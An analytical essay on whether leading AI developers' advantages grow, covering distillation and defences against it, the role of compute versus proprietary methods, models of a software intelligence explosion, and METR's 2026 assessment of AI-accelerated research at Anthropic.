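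Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap several-fold but does not close it. Some of the evidence measures savings in tokens and some measures savings in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. Epoch also assumes that the follower can keep getting good outputs from the best models, and it does not rule out a breakthrough that could let a follower compete at the frontier.

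### New barriers

Since o1, American developers have increasingly hidden their models' full reasoning, which is more useful for distillation than the final answers. DeepSeek is now struggling with this restriction, according to a report in The Information that Tom's Hardware cites. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also started sharing information about distillation attempts in April 2026, The Insider reports.

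In October, Anthropic claimed in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new measures had cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90 to 99%. The measures limit the movement of reasoning transcripts between accounts, block requests that try to extract the reasoning, and penalise persistent offenders (The Tribune, *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*). Anthropic says that it gave up significant revenue by turning this traffic away. It also says that Zhipu distilled Claude's hacking abilities while developing GLM-5.3. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*).

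A campaign that used to collect 130 billion tokens would still get 13 billion after a 90% cut, over three times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. After a 99% cut, it would get 1.3 billion, about a third of DeepSeek's total. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's percentages cover only reasoning, while the 130 billion covers everything in the exchanges. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that the figures are Anthropic's own and apply only to its platform, so distillers may have moved to other companies' models. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that he considers distillation "an unavoidable problem".

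A developer can prevent distillation more reliably by not releasing the model to the public, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos Preview. But withholding the model costs the developer sales and doesn't stop rivals from reconstructing it once they have heard what it can do.

Secrecy now affects outside audits as well. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted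 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but did not want to give others a "roadmap" for going faster.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep its methods secret. Its safety argument also has some merit, because the redacted passages were about what was speeding up its research, and a rival could use that information. Earlier audits also relied on confidential material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, lists no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each approved what METR could disclose from their unpublished evidence, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

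### Is the spread slowing?

The barriers to the spread of techniques are certainly higher than they were in 2024. If techniques were spreading more slowly, the lag between developers would grow, and the evidence on that is mixed. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws within about six months, and leading Chinese models have mostly stayed four to seven months behind in general ability. But Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

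It is too soon to see the effect of the newest defences. Anthropic announced its results in October 2026, and developers may already have collected much of the data for models that came out that autumn. If distillation has been the main reason the lag is short, the lag should grow during 2027, first in the skills that distillers most wanted, such as programming and tool use. A growing lag would not prove this, though, because access to chips is also changing. According to Reuters, cited by Tom's Hardware, Zhipu has postponed releases because it can no longer get as many advanced chips.

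The spread of some techniques may be speeding up. Longpre points out that companies can release improved versions every week or two because so much progress now comes after pretraining. Followers also benefit, since they can apply the same kind of improvement to a model they already have. Anthropic's two-week reproduction of reasoning, if it happened, is an extreme example.

### Copying a result and keeping pace

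A company that relies on distillation can begin only after its rival has released a model. Its lag is roughly:

lag = time the leader withholds the model + time to collect outputs + time to train + time to release

If the leader releases a model one month after finishing it, and the follower then spends one month collecting its outputs, two months training on them and no time preparing a release, the follower is four months behind. If the leader waits four months instead of one, the lag grows to seven. If the leader never releases the model, the follower cannot use distillation to copy its abilities and must rely on the other routes.

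By copying, a follower could stay four months behind indefinitely, provided that the leader kept releasing its models. It would reach any fixed level of ability soon after the leader, but it would never take the lead, and it would fall further behind in ability if progress sped up and copying did not. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI had announced its next reasoning model, o3. DeepSeek had copied the result very quickly, but to keep pace it needed to invent the next improvement itself or copy again.

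## Does computing power or secret method decide who is at the frontier?

If compute decides who is at the frontier, the few companies that can pay for enough of it should reach transformative AI at about the same time, but if a secret method decides it, the company that finds the method could arrive alone. In the most detailed statistical study of the question, which covers models up to early 2025, compute accounts for most of the top models' performance. However, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fairly little compute, which suggests that better methods are important. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because developers spend most of their compute searching for better methods.

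### Separating scale from skill

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, adjusted for guessing. They estimated training compute as six operations per parameter per token, then fitted this equation:

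log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which is zero at 50%. The equation has four terms besides the constant:

- Scale is the part of the score that training compute predicts.
- The period effect captures progress that all developers share, such as published methods. The study divides its two and a half years into three periods.
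- The developer effect is the "secret sauce", meaning whatever lets one company regularly get more from the same compute. It could be better data, better engineering or a stronger model to learn from.
- The model effect is everything left over, including luck, specialisation and any change in a company's methods over time.

Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That lifts a score of 50% to about 69%, or a score of 90% to about 95%. The same slope converts the other effects into compute:

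equivalent compute = 10^(effect ÷ 0.79)

A developer effect of 0.3 is therefore equivalent to using 10^0.38, or about 2.4, times the compute. By this measure, shared progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to using 7.5 times the compute. Nearly all of it had appeared by the middle period, and the estimate for the last period is no higher.

The developer effects vary much more. The table compares each company with a group of small developers, and the last column shows whether the estimate differs from zero at the usual 95% level.

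| Developer | Effect on log-odds | Equivalent compute | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 2.3 times | No |
| Meta | 0.54 | 4.8 times | No |
| Google | 0.63 | 6.2 times | Yes |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 7.0 times | Yes |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 8.7 times | No |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 10 times | No |
| xAI | 0.89 | 13 times | No |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 23 times | Yes |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 60.5 times | Yes |
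| Nvidia | 1.41 | 61 times | Yes |

Models from the same company also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. After accounting for compute, date and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. If each developer had one reliable secret recipe, its models would probably be more alike.

At the frontier, compute outweighs all of this. The best model in the data's first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 30.2%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute. The log-odds rose by 2.5, and Mertens and colleagues break the rise down as follows:

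| Source | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Scale | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 |
| Model effect | −1.3 |

(The parts add up to 2.6 because of rounding.) Scale alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. It explains 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's, the source of the study's headline figure of 80–90%.

Methods matter more for small models. The compute that a major developer needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, with shared progress and developer effects contributing about equally. The small model at the end of that comparison is Minitron 4B. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and training the remainder to imitate the original, so its compute figure implies only about 100 billion training tokens. Some of its apparent efficiency therefore comes from compute that Nvidia had already spent on the larger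 model.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. If they are right, a secret method could help a company sell cheap models without putting it far ahead of equally rich rivals.

### The weak points in the 80–90% figure

The estimates are least certain for the companies that matter most here. OpenAI's developer effect has a standard error of 0.69, so a rough 95% interval for its efficiency runs from a fifth of a small developer's to about 550 times as much. Anthropic's and xAI's intervals are nearly as wide or wider. The good evidence for secret methods comes mostly from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia that were making efficient small models, and it is little help in judging whether OpenAI had a method that Anthropic lacked.

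The comparison also exaggerates the growth in compute because it starts from Llama 2 70B, the best model of its period in this data. GPT-4 had been available since March 2023 and was far stronger, so starting from GPT-4 would show a smaller rise in both compute and score.

GPT-4.5 is an awkward end point too. Its compute, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, because OpenAI has not published the figure. The model was also unusually inefficient. The change of −1.3 in the model effect is equivalent to discarding more than 97% of the compute. When a huge model uses its compute badly, this kind of breakdown attributes nearly all of the model's capability to scale.

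Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without LifeArchitect.ai's estimates and again found that scale contributed most. The best model then becomes DeepSeek V3, with 73.2%. But their figure for V3's compute, 10^25.8 FLOP, matches their formula only if it counts all of V3's 671 billion parameters. Counting only the parameters that V3 uses for each token gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 18 times less. On that count, V3 used only four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B:

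0.79 × log₁₀(4) = 0.5

The log-odds rose by 1.8 between the two models, so scale would explain roughly a quarter of the improvement. This correction is rough, because a proper one would recount every model of V3's design and refit the equation. Still, it suggests that better methods, many of them DeepSeek's own, account for most of the improvement between these two models.

The study's design has other limits. It relies mainly on one test, although scale also dominated on a set of hard mathematics problems, where it explained 73–75% of the top models' performance. Each developer's effect is held fixed for the whole period, so an important discovery by a company in 2024 would appear only as unexplained variation between its models. The data end in March 2025, and the main analysis leaves out reasoning models. Including the ten available reasoning models reduced the estimated role of scale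 at the frontier, though scale remained the largest factor.

The returns to scale also look smaller among large models. For the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute adds 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79, which would raise a score of 50% to 61% rather than 69%.

### Anthropic's small training runs

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that outsiders overestimate how much compute the company uses to train Claude. Most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and some took much less. He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a later clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

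The available figures for other models are mostly estimates:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Published size and token count |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 4 × 10^27 | LifeArchitect.ai's estimate |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Anthropic's statement |

Grok 4 used at least five times as much compute as most of the Claude models that came out the following year. If scale explained nearly everything, Grok 4 should have been better. But the models are from different years, and shared progress helps whoever trains later. At the pace Mertens and colleagues measured, shared progress is worth about 3.5 times the compute each year:

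5 × 10^26 ÷ 3.5 = 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

Any competent developer could therefore have matched Grok 4 a year later with not much more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic surpassed it, which suggests that methods improved faster in 2026 than during the period the study covered, or that Anthropic's methods were better than most. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released three days apart in February 2025, are a fairer test of whether computing power decides who is at the frontier. 24 Канал's *Anthropic створила ШІ, який "вміє думати" у рази дешевше за конкурентів* reports that Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Sonnet scored 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index, and GPT-4.5 scored 137. If LifeArchitect.ai's estimate is close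 to right, OpenAI used about 40 times as much compute on GPT-4.5 as Anthropic used on Sonnet.

Much of that difference came from Sonnet being a reasoning model. The approach was not Anthropic's secret, since OpenAI had introduced it with o1 five months earlier but did not use it in GPT-4.5. So a method can improve a model more than a large multiple of compute would and still give nobody a lasting lead, if rivals can reproduce it in a few months.

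To show that Anthropic has a private advantage, we would need to know how much compute its rivals used in 2026. McCandlish said he did not have their data, but Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for regulating large developers' models to 10^25 FLOP, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most. That makes the claim of greater efficiency a little more credible, since a company would not normally ask for rules that bind it more tightly than they bind its competitors. Anthropic's redactions to METR's audit also suggest it has methods worth protecting.

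"Most" allows for exceptions, which could be the top models. Replying to backslashN, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement would still be true if Mythos, Fable and perhaps Opus 5.5 had each used more than 10^26 FLOP. He considers a figure of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. An earlier forum estimate, in *my picture of the present in ai*, put Mythos at about 10^27. These are outsiders' guesses, and Nesov had to lower his own estimate for the Opus 4 models after the disclosure. If the guesses are roughly right, Anthropic needed large training runs for its biggest advances and used small ones for the rest of its range.

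Nesov also guesses that improvements from 2026 cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. A developer that had them could build something like Fable 5 with 10^26 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26. That would favour Anthropic only while it kept the improvements to itself. Once they spread, more companies could afford to reach the same level, and backslashN worries that this would make a slowdown based on monitoring large computing clusters much harder to enforce.

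### The final run and the experiments before it

Training compute covers only the run that produces the finished model. Most of a developer's compute goes to earlier experiments that test designs, data mixtures and reinforcement-learning tasks, often in runs large enough to show whether an idea will work at full scale.

Kaplan's explanation of Anthropic's figures depends on the same distinction. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one run, if its research keeps getting more productive. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training examples that models write).

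A run of 10^26 FLOP is small compared with what a leading company owns. The forum estimate of Mythos's compute assumes that the largest AI companies had data centres drawing 1 to 2 gigawatts each in late 2025. It takes a 300-megawatt share of that, about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and assumes that training uses 40% of the chips' peak speed in low-precision arithmetic:

4 × 10^20 FLOP per second × 40% = 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP per second

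10^26 ÷ (1.6 × 10^20) = 625,000 seconds, or about 7 days

On those assumptions, a company with a gigawatt could fit about 170 such runs into a year if it did nothing else. In practice it also has to serve customers, but the final run clearly takes up little of its computing capacity. A company with only 20,000 H100s could do the same run in about ten weeks.

The poorer company lacks the method. Suppose that finding a method that doubles efficiency takes 100 experiments of 10^25 FLOP each, or 10^27 FLOP in all, and that the final run using it needs only 10^26. An outsider who looks at the final run sees an efficient model and credits a clever method, although finding that method took ten times as much compute as the run. A rival can skip most of that compute only if it learns the method from someone else, for example through a paper or a former employee.

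Compute and secret methods are partly the same advantage, because companies with more compute can test more ideas and so should find more of the useful ones. Secrecy determines how long they keep the benefit. A small laboratory is therefore less likely to overtake everyone with one discovery, though it still could if the discovery depends on an idea that nobody with more chips has thought to test.

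The regression probably understates the effect of compute, because Mertens and colleagues count only the compute used to train the model itself. Any method that a company found by running thousands of experiments therefore appears as a developer or model effect. McCandlish's figure is likewise weak evidence against the importance of money, because it shows only that the final training run can be cheap at a company that can afford a great deal of research.

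Outsiders rarely know how a company divides its compute. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers disclose this, along with how much of their research is done by AI and how well people oversee their AI agents. If several companies published how they split compute between experiments, final training runs and serving customers, outsiders could test whether the companies that experiment most also improve fastest.

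### Who has the compute

A few American companies have far more compute than anyone else. If the forum estimate is right, the largest of them differed in compute by no more than about a factor of two in late 2025. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent ten times as much as MiniMax and Zhipu combined that year, and OpenAI spent even more.

The regression suggests that, with everything else equal, a company with half the leader's training compute would score 76% where the leader scores 80%, and a company with a tenth would score 64%. The richest developers would then be close together and the rest visibly behind, which is roughly what the capability index shows. But money doesn't explain all the gaps in the index, because Google, Meta and xAI also have very large data centres, and in September 2026 they were about as far behind as the best Chinese companies.

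Total budgets are hard to compare between countries, so Epoch AI looks partly at training runs. The gap between the largest American and Chinese runs has grown, though not dramatically. The largest run does not always produce the best model. Epoch thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, and guesses the same about Doubao Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance. Epoch tentatively believes that the overall compute gap between the countries has stayed about the same, and that this is why the capability gap has too.

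Epoch expects the compute gap between American and Chinese companies to widen, if anything, over the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres that will each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips. Export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, and Chinese manufacturers are behind in making their own. Epoch is much less sure about the longer run, because China could catch up in chipmaking or the controls could change.

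Chinese companies can get around American chip controls by smuggling chips or renting them. The controls began as limits on exports, and a company that rents computing time in another country's data centre doesn't import anything. In January 2026, the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the controls to chips that customers use over the internet.

Limits on renting chips would probably hurt experiments more than final training runs. A developer could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 rented H100s in ten weeks, so the authorities would have to catch a fairly short contract to prevent it, whereas experiments need chips all year. A Chinese company that lost access to rented chips might therefore still be able to train a good model with methods it already knew, but it would find new ones more slowly and depend more on copying. Its lag behind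 the leaders might then grow only gradually, as it ran out of known improvements to use.

### Whether the advantage of scale shrinks

Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the secret-sauce study, has also argued that an advantage in compute will matter less over time. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Thompson claim that models with small compute budgets, which they call meek models, will come close to the best ones. Their argument starts from diminishing returns. Pretraining loss falls towards a floor set by how unpredictable text is, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a smaller amount of the loss that remains above the floor:

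loss = floor + k × compute^(−a)

Suppose that a is 0.15, which is realistic for language models. Every tenfold increase in compute then removes 29% of the remaining loss. If a leader always has ten times as much compute as a follower, the gap in loss between them also shrinks by 29% each time both scale up tenfold.

The more surprising claim is that the gap eventually closes even if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster. In this made-up example, the leader's compute grows a hundredfold whenever the follower's grows tenfold:

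| Follower's compute | Leader's compute | Follower's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.400 | 0.283 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.283 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.200 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 0.142 | 0.036 | 0.106 |

The gap widens at first, then narrows, because the leader has almost nothing left to gain while the follower is still improving.

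The timing weakens this argument for near-simultaneous arrival. In the example, the gap falls below its starting level only after the leader's compute has grown more than 10,000-fold. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, that means a run of more than 10^30 FLOP, which would take the one-gigawatt fleet above about 60 years. If the leader's advantage keeps growing like this, transformative AI could easily arrive while the gap is still widening. The argument is much stronger if the leader's advantage stays at about tenfold, because the gap then starts shrinking immediately.

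A small gap in loss can also mean a large gap in usefulness. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. On a 100-step task that any mistake would ruin, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90%. In Mertens and colleagues' equation, ten times the compute always adds the same amount to the log-odds, so the equation gives no evidence that a fixed ratio of compute loses value as models grow. Their weaker result for large models is some evidence that it does, though that sample has only 61 models.

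A more basic difficulty is that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's model describes learning to predict a fixed body of text, where error can fall only so far. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises programming or research by trial and error, has no such obvious limit. OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o despite having almost the same pretraining loss. If most future progress comes from reinforcement learning, meek models could match the leading models at predicting text and still be well behind at the work that would make AI transformative.

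## Would AI that does AI research widen the leader's gap?

AI that does AI research would widen the leader's gap in ability if it kept accelerating progress, even if every rival stayed the same number of months behind. Anthropic's pace of improvement roughly doubled in the year to October 2026, by the best outside estimate, and its use of AI was probably the main reason. But a single doubling doesn't show that the pace will keep rising, and other developers may be getting much of the same benefit.

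### From the 2008 debate to the software intelligence explosion

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI that improves its own design gets better at making the next improvement, whereas a human inventor's brain isn't improved by the invention. He thought such gains could compound so quickly that one project would outgrow the rest of the world. As evidence from evolution, he noted that human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzees' and share much of their design, but only humans have been to the Moon. Hanson replied that a capable mind depends on a huge stock of knowledge and tools, which no project could build alone. He therefore expected a project that traded with others and copied them to outgrow one that relied on itself.

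In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano agreed that AI would speed up its own development but expected the speedup to be gradual. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He rejected the chimpanzee comparison because evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build technology, while AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage.

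Christiano's argument makes a sudden jump seem less likely, but we can't infer from it how far apart two developers would be. Progress can be smooth but so fast that a two-month lag leaves the follower with a much weaker system. Kokotajlo's argument that a gradual takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage relies on this possibility.

Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit, have studied a narrower version of Yudkowsky's idea. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, asks whether AI could keep accelerating progress through better algorithms alone, with no additional chips. New chip factories take years to build, but a developer can start using a better algorithm much sooner. In a later paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that there was about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of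 AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

If a developer made three years of progress in one year, a rival two months behind would be missing progress that used to take six months. If the developer made ten years of progress in one year, the rival would be missing 20 months' worth.

### Two laboratories on the same curve

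Suppose that two laboratories improve in exactly the same way, except that the follower does everything a fixed time later. If ability doubles at regular intervals, then:

leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If the follower is two months behind and ability doubles every four months, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If ability doubles every month, the same two-month lag makes the leader four times as capable. At either growth rate, the ratio stays constant over time. With a fixed lag, it rises only if growth is faster than exponential, meaning each doubling takes less time than the one before.

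The ECI scale fits this picture fairly well, because adding points on it corresponds to multiplying ability. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that a gain of about five ECI points doubles the length of the benchmark tasks a model completes 80% of the time. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, task length doubles roughly every 4.3 months. At 56 points a year, it would double about once a month.

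Whether doublings get shorter depends on a quantity that Eth and Davidson call *r*. It is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good provides twice as much research effort on the same chips. But good ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling takes more effort than the last. Combining the two effects gives:

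time for one doubling ÷ time for the doubling before it = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the extra effort outweighs the growing difficulty, and slows if *r* is below 1. The table shows this for two laboratories two months apart, starting when the leader's next doubling takes four months. After ten doublings, the leader's software is about a thousand times as good as it was at the start.

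| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Leader ÷ follower at the start | Leader ÷ follower after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 98 months | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | The same | 40 months | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 25 months | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 13 months | 1.3 | 32 |

Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of *r* was about 1.2, with plausible values well above and below 1. The table shows that the leader's gap depends heavily on *r*. If *r* is 1.2, the follower's system is still 40% as good as the leader's after two years of explosive growth, but if *r* is 2, it is 3% as good after little more than a year.

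### What would shrink or stretch the lag

The fixed lag is an assumption, and real followers don't simply repeat the leader's history. They can copy, which Hanson thought would keep them close. Suppose that every ECI point of difference gives the follower something to learn from the leader, and so adds a little to the follower's pace:

follower's pace = its own pace + copying rate × gap

The gap then settles at the size where the follower moves as fast as the leader:

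gap = (leader's pace − follower's own pace) ÷ copying rate

If the leader gains 28 points a year, and the follower gains 14 from its own research plus two from copying for each point it is behind, the gap settles at 7 points. The leader covers that in three months. If the leader doubles its pace again, to 56 points a year, and the follower's own research is no faster, the gap settles at 21 points, or 4.5 months of the leader's progress. If copying were twice as effective, that gap would be 10.5 points. A faster leader therefore pulls further ahead, but copying stops the gap from growing without limit unless the leader keeps accelerating. The copying rate is invented, and secrecy would lower it.

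Leaks could help the follower even if the leader slowed down. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider an agreement in which developers limit pretraining loss but keep looking for better algorithms. The developers would build up a stock of unused methods, which rivals could steal or learn of through leaks. A company that broke the agreement could also use its own stock to catch up quickly with the trend from before the agreement.

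The follower's lag would grow if the leader had more computing power. For example, if the next milestone takes the follower 12 months of research and the leader's extra chips let it work 1.4 times as fast, the leader needs only 8.6 months. A two-month lag at the last milestone then becomes 5.4 months at the next one.

AI assistance could widen the leader's gap because it uses a lot of computing power. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's figures, that the company's researchers at the 90th percentile of use were each using about $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, double the level in early July. At that rate, each of them would use nearly $2 million worth over a working year. The real cost may be a tenth of that if the figure uses the prices customers pay, but a company with a tenth of OpenAI's compute would still struggle to give its staff as much help.

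A limit to progress would let the follower catch up. If software can only get so good on a given set of chips, the leader will stop improving at that limit, and a follower on the same trajectory will reach it two months later. Until then, the follower's disadvantage could be very large.

A shortage of compute for experiments would instead limit how much the leader's advantage grows. Davidson finds it plausible that compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. If the cap were four times today's pace, the doubling time would shorten from four months to one, and the leader's advantage over a developer two months behind would rise from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 4 and stay there.

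### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether any of this has begun comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

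METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's internal capability index, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Using additional evidence that Anthropic redacted, METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

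METR had not expected this. It had reasoned that Anthropic could not speed up much without greatly increasing some input, because research gets harder and progress had depended on growing compute, according to a German version of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

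Anthropic's estimates were somewhat lower than METR's. Its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and its report on Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

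In the two-laboratory model, the change is noticeable but not explosive. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, the recent trend is about 29 AECI points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year before October 2025. On the public index, five points roughly double the length of task a model can do. If the same is true of AECI, a two-month lag used to make the leader's task length 1.4 times the follower's and now makes it about 1.9 times. These ratios are approximate because points on the two indexes may not be exactly the same size.

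### A jump or a steeper slope

The data may instead reflect a single jump, because Claude Mythos Preview was so much better than Anthropic's earlier models. A jump in the middle of a series makes the average slope steeper. dprkay refitted METR's chart with both a jump and a change of slope at Mythos, and the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. It was 1.69 times when dprkay allowed ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview for researchers to start benefiting from it.

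A jump widens the leader's gap once, and a rival that makes a similar jump closes it again, whereas a steeper slope widens the gap every month until rivals speed up too. Anthropic got both a jump and a steeper slope on dprkay's fits, which are informal and use a few uncertain scores, and the increase in slope was smaller than METR's headline figure.

The baseline may also be misleading. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. dprkay guesses that Anthropic moved about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and twice as fast only recently.

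### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, a figure that Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports. Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, and other causes alone about 1.2 times as fast. METR says that the 80% figure is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is more confident that the growth of training compute did not speed up.

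But money also buys things other than compute for final training runs. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This could fit with METR's finding if Anthropic spent the money on staff, data or experiments. dprkay points out that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report ranked hiring first or second among the causes. If hiring explains more of the speed-up than METR thinks, a rival could match it by raising money, and the speed-up would be weaker evidence that AI is improving itself.

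Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher than 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its case.

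Output of code is an equally poor guide. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in merged lines of code with Mythos, but METR (2026) notes that lines of code are hard to convert into research productivity. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, models how the parts of the job that AI doesn't speed up limit the total. In the simplest version of this limit:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work not sped up + share sped up ÷ speed-up of that share)

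If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go about twice as fast. The employees' answers could therefore be honest, and even accurate for the tasks they had in mind, while Anthropic's pace only doubled. In this example, making AI infinitely fast at those tasks would raise the overall speedup only from 2 times to 2.2 times. To go much faster, Anthropic would need AI to take over the other 45%, which includes choosing what to investigate and judging whether a result is real.

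### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's published loss data suggest an even larger acceleration. Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data. The first falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and the second falls by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The researchers left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit, so the result doesn't depend on it.

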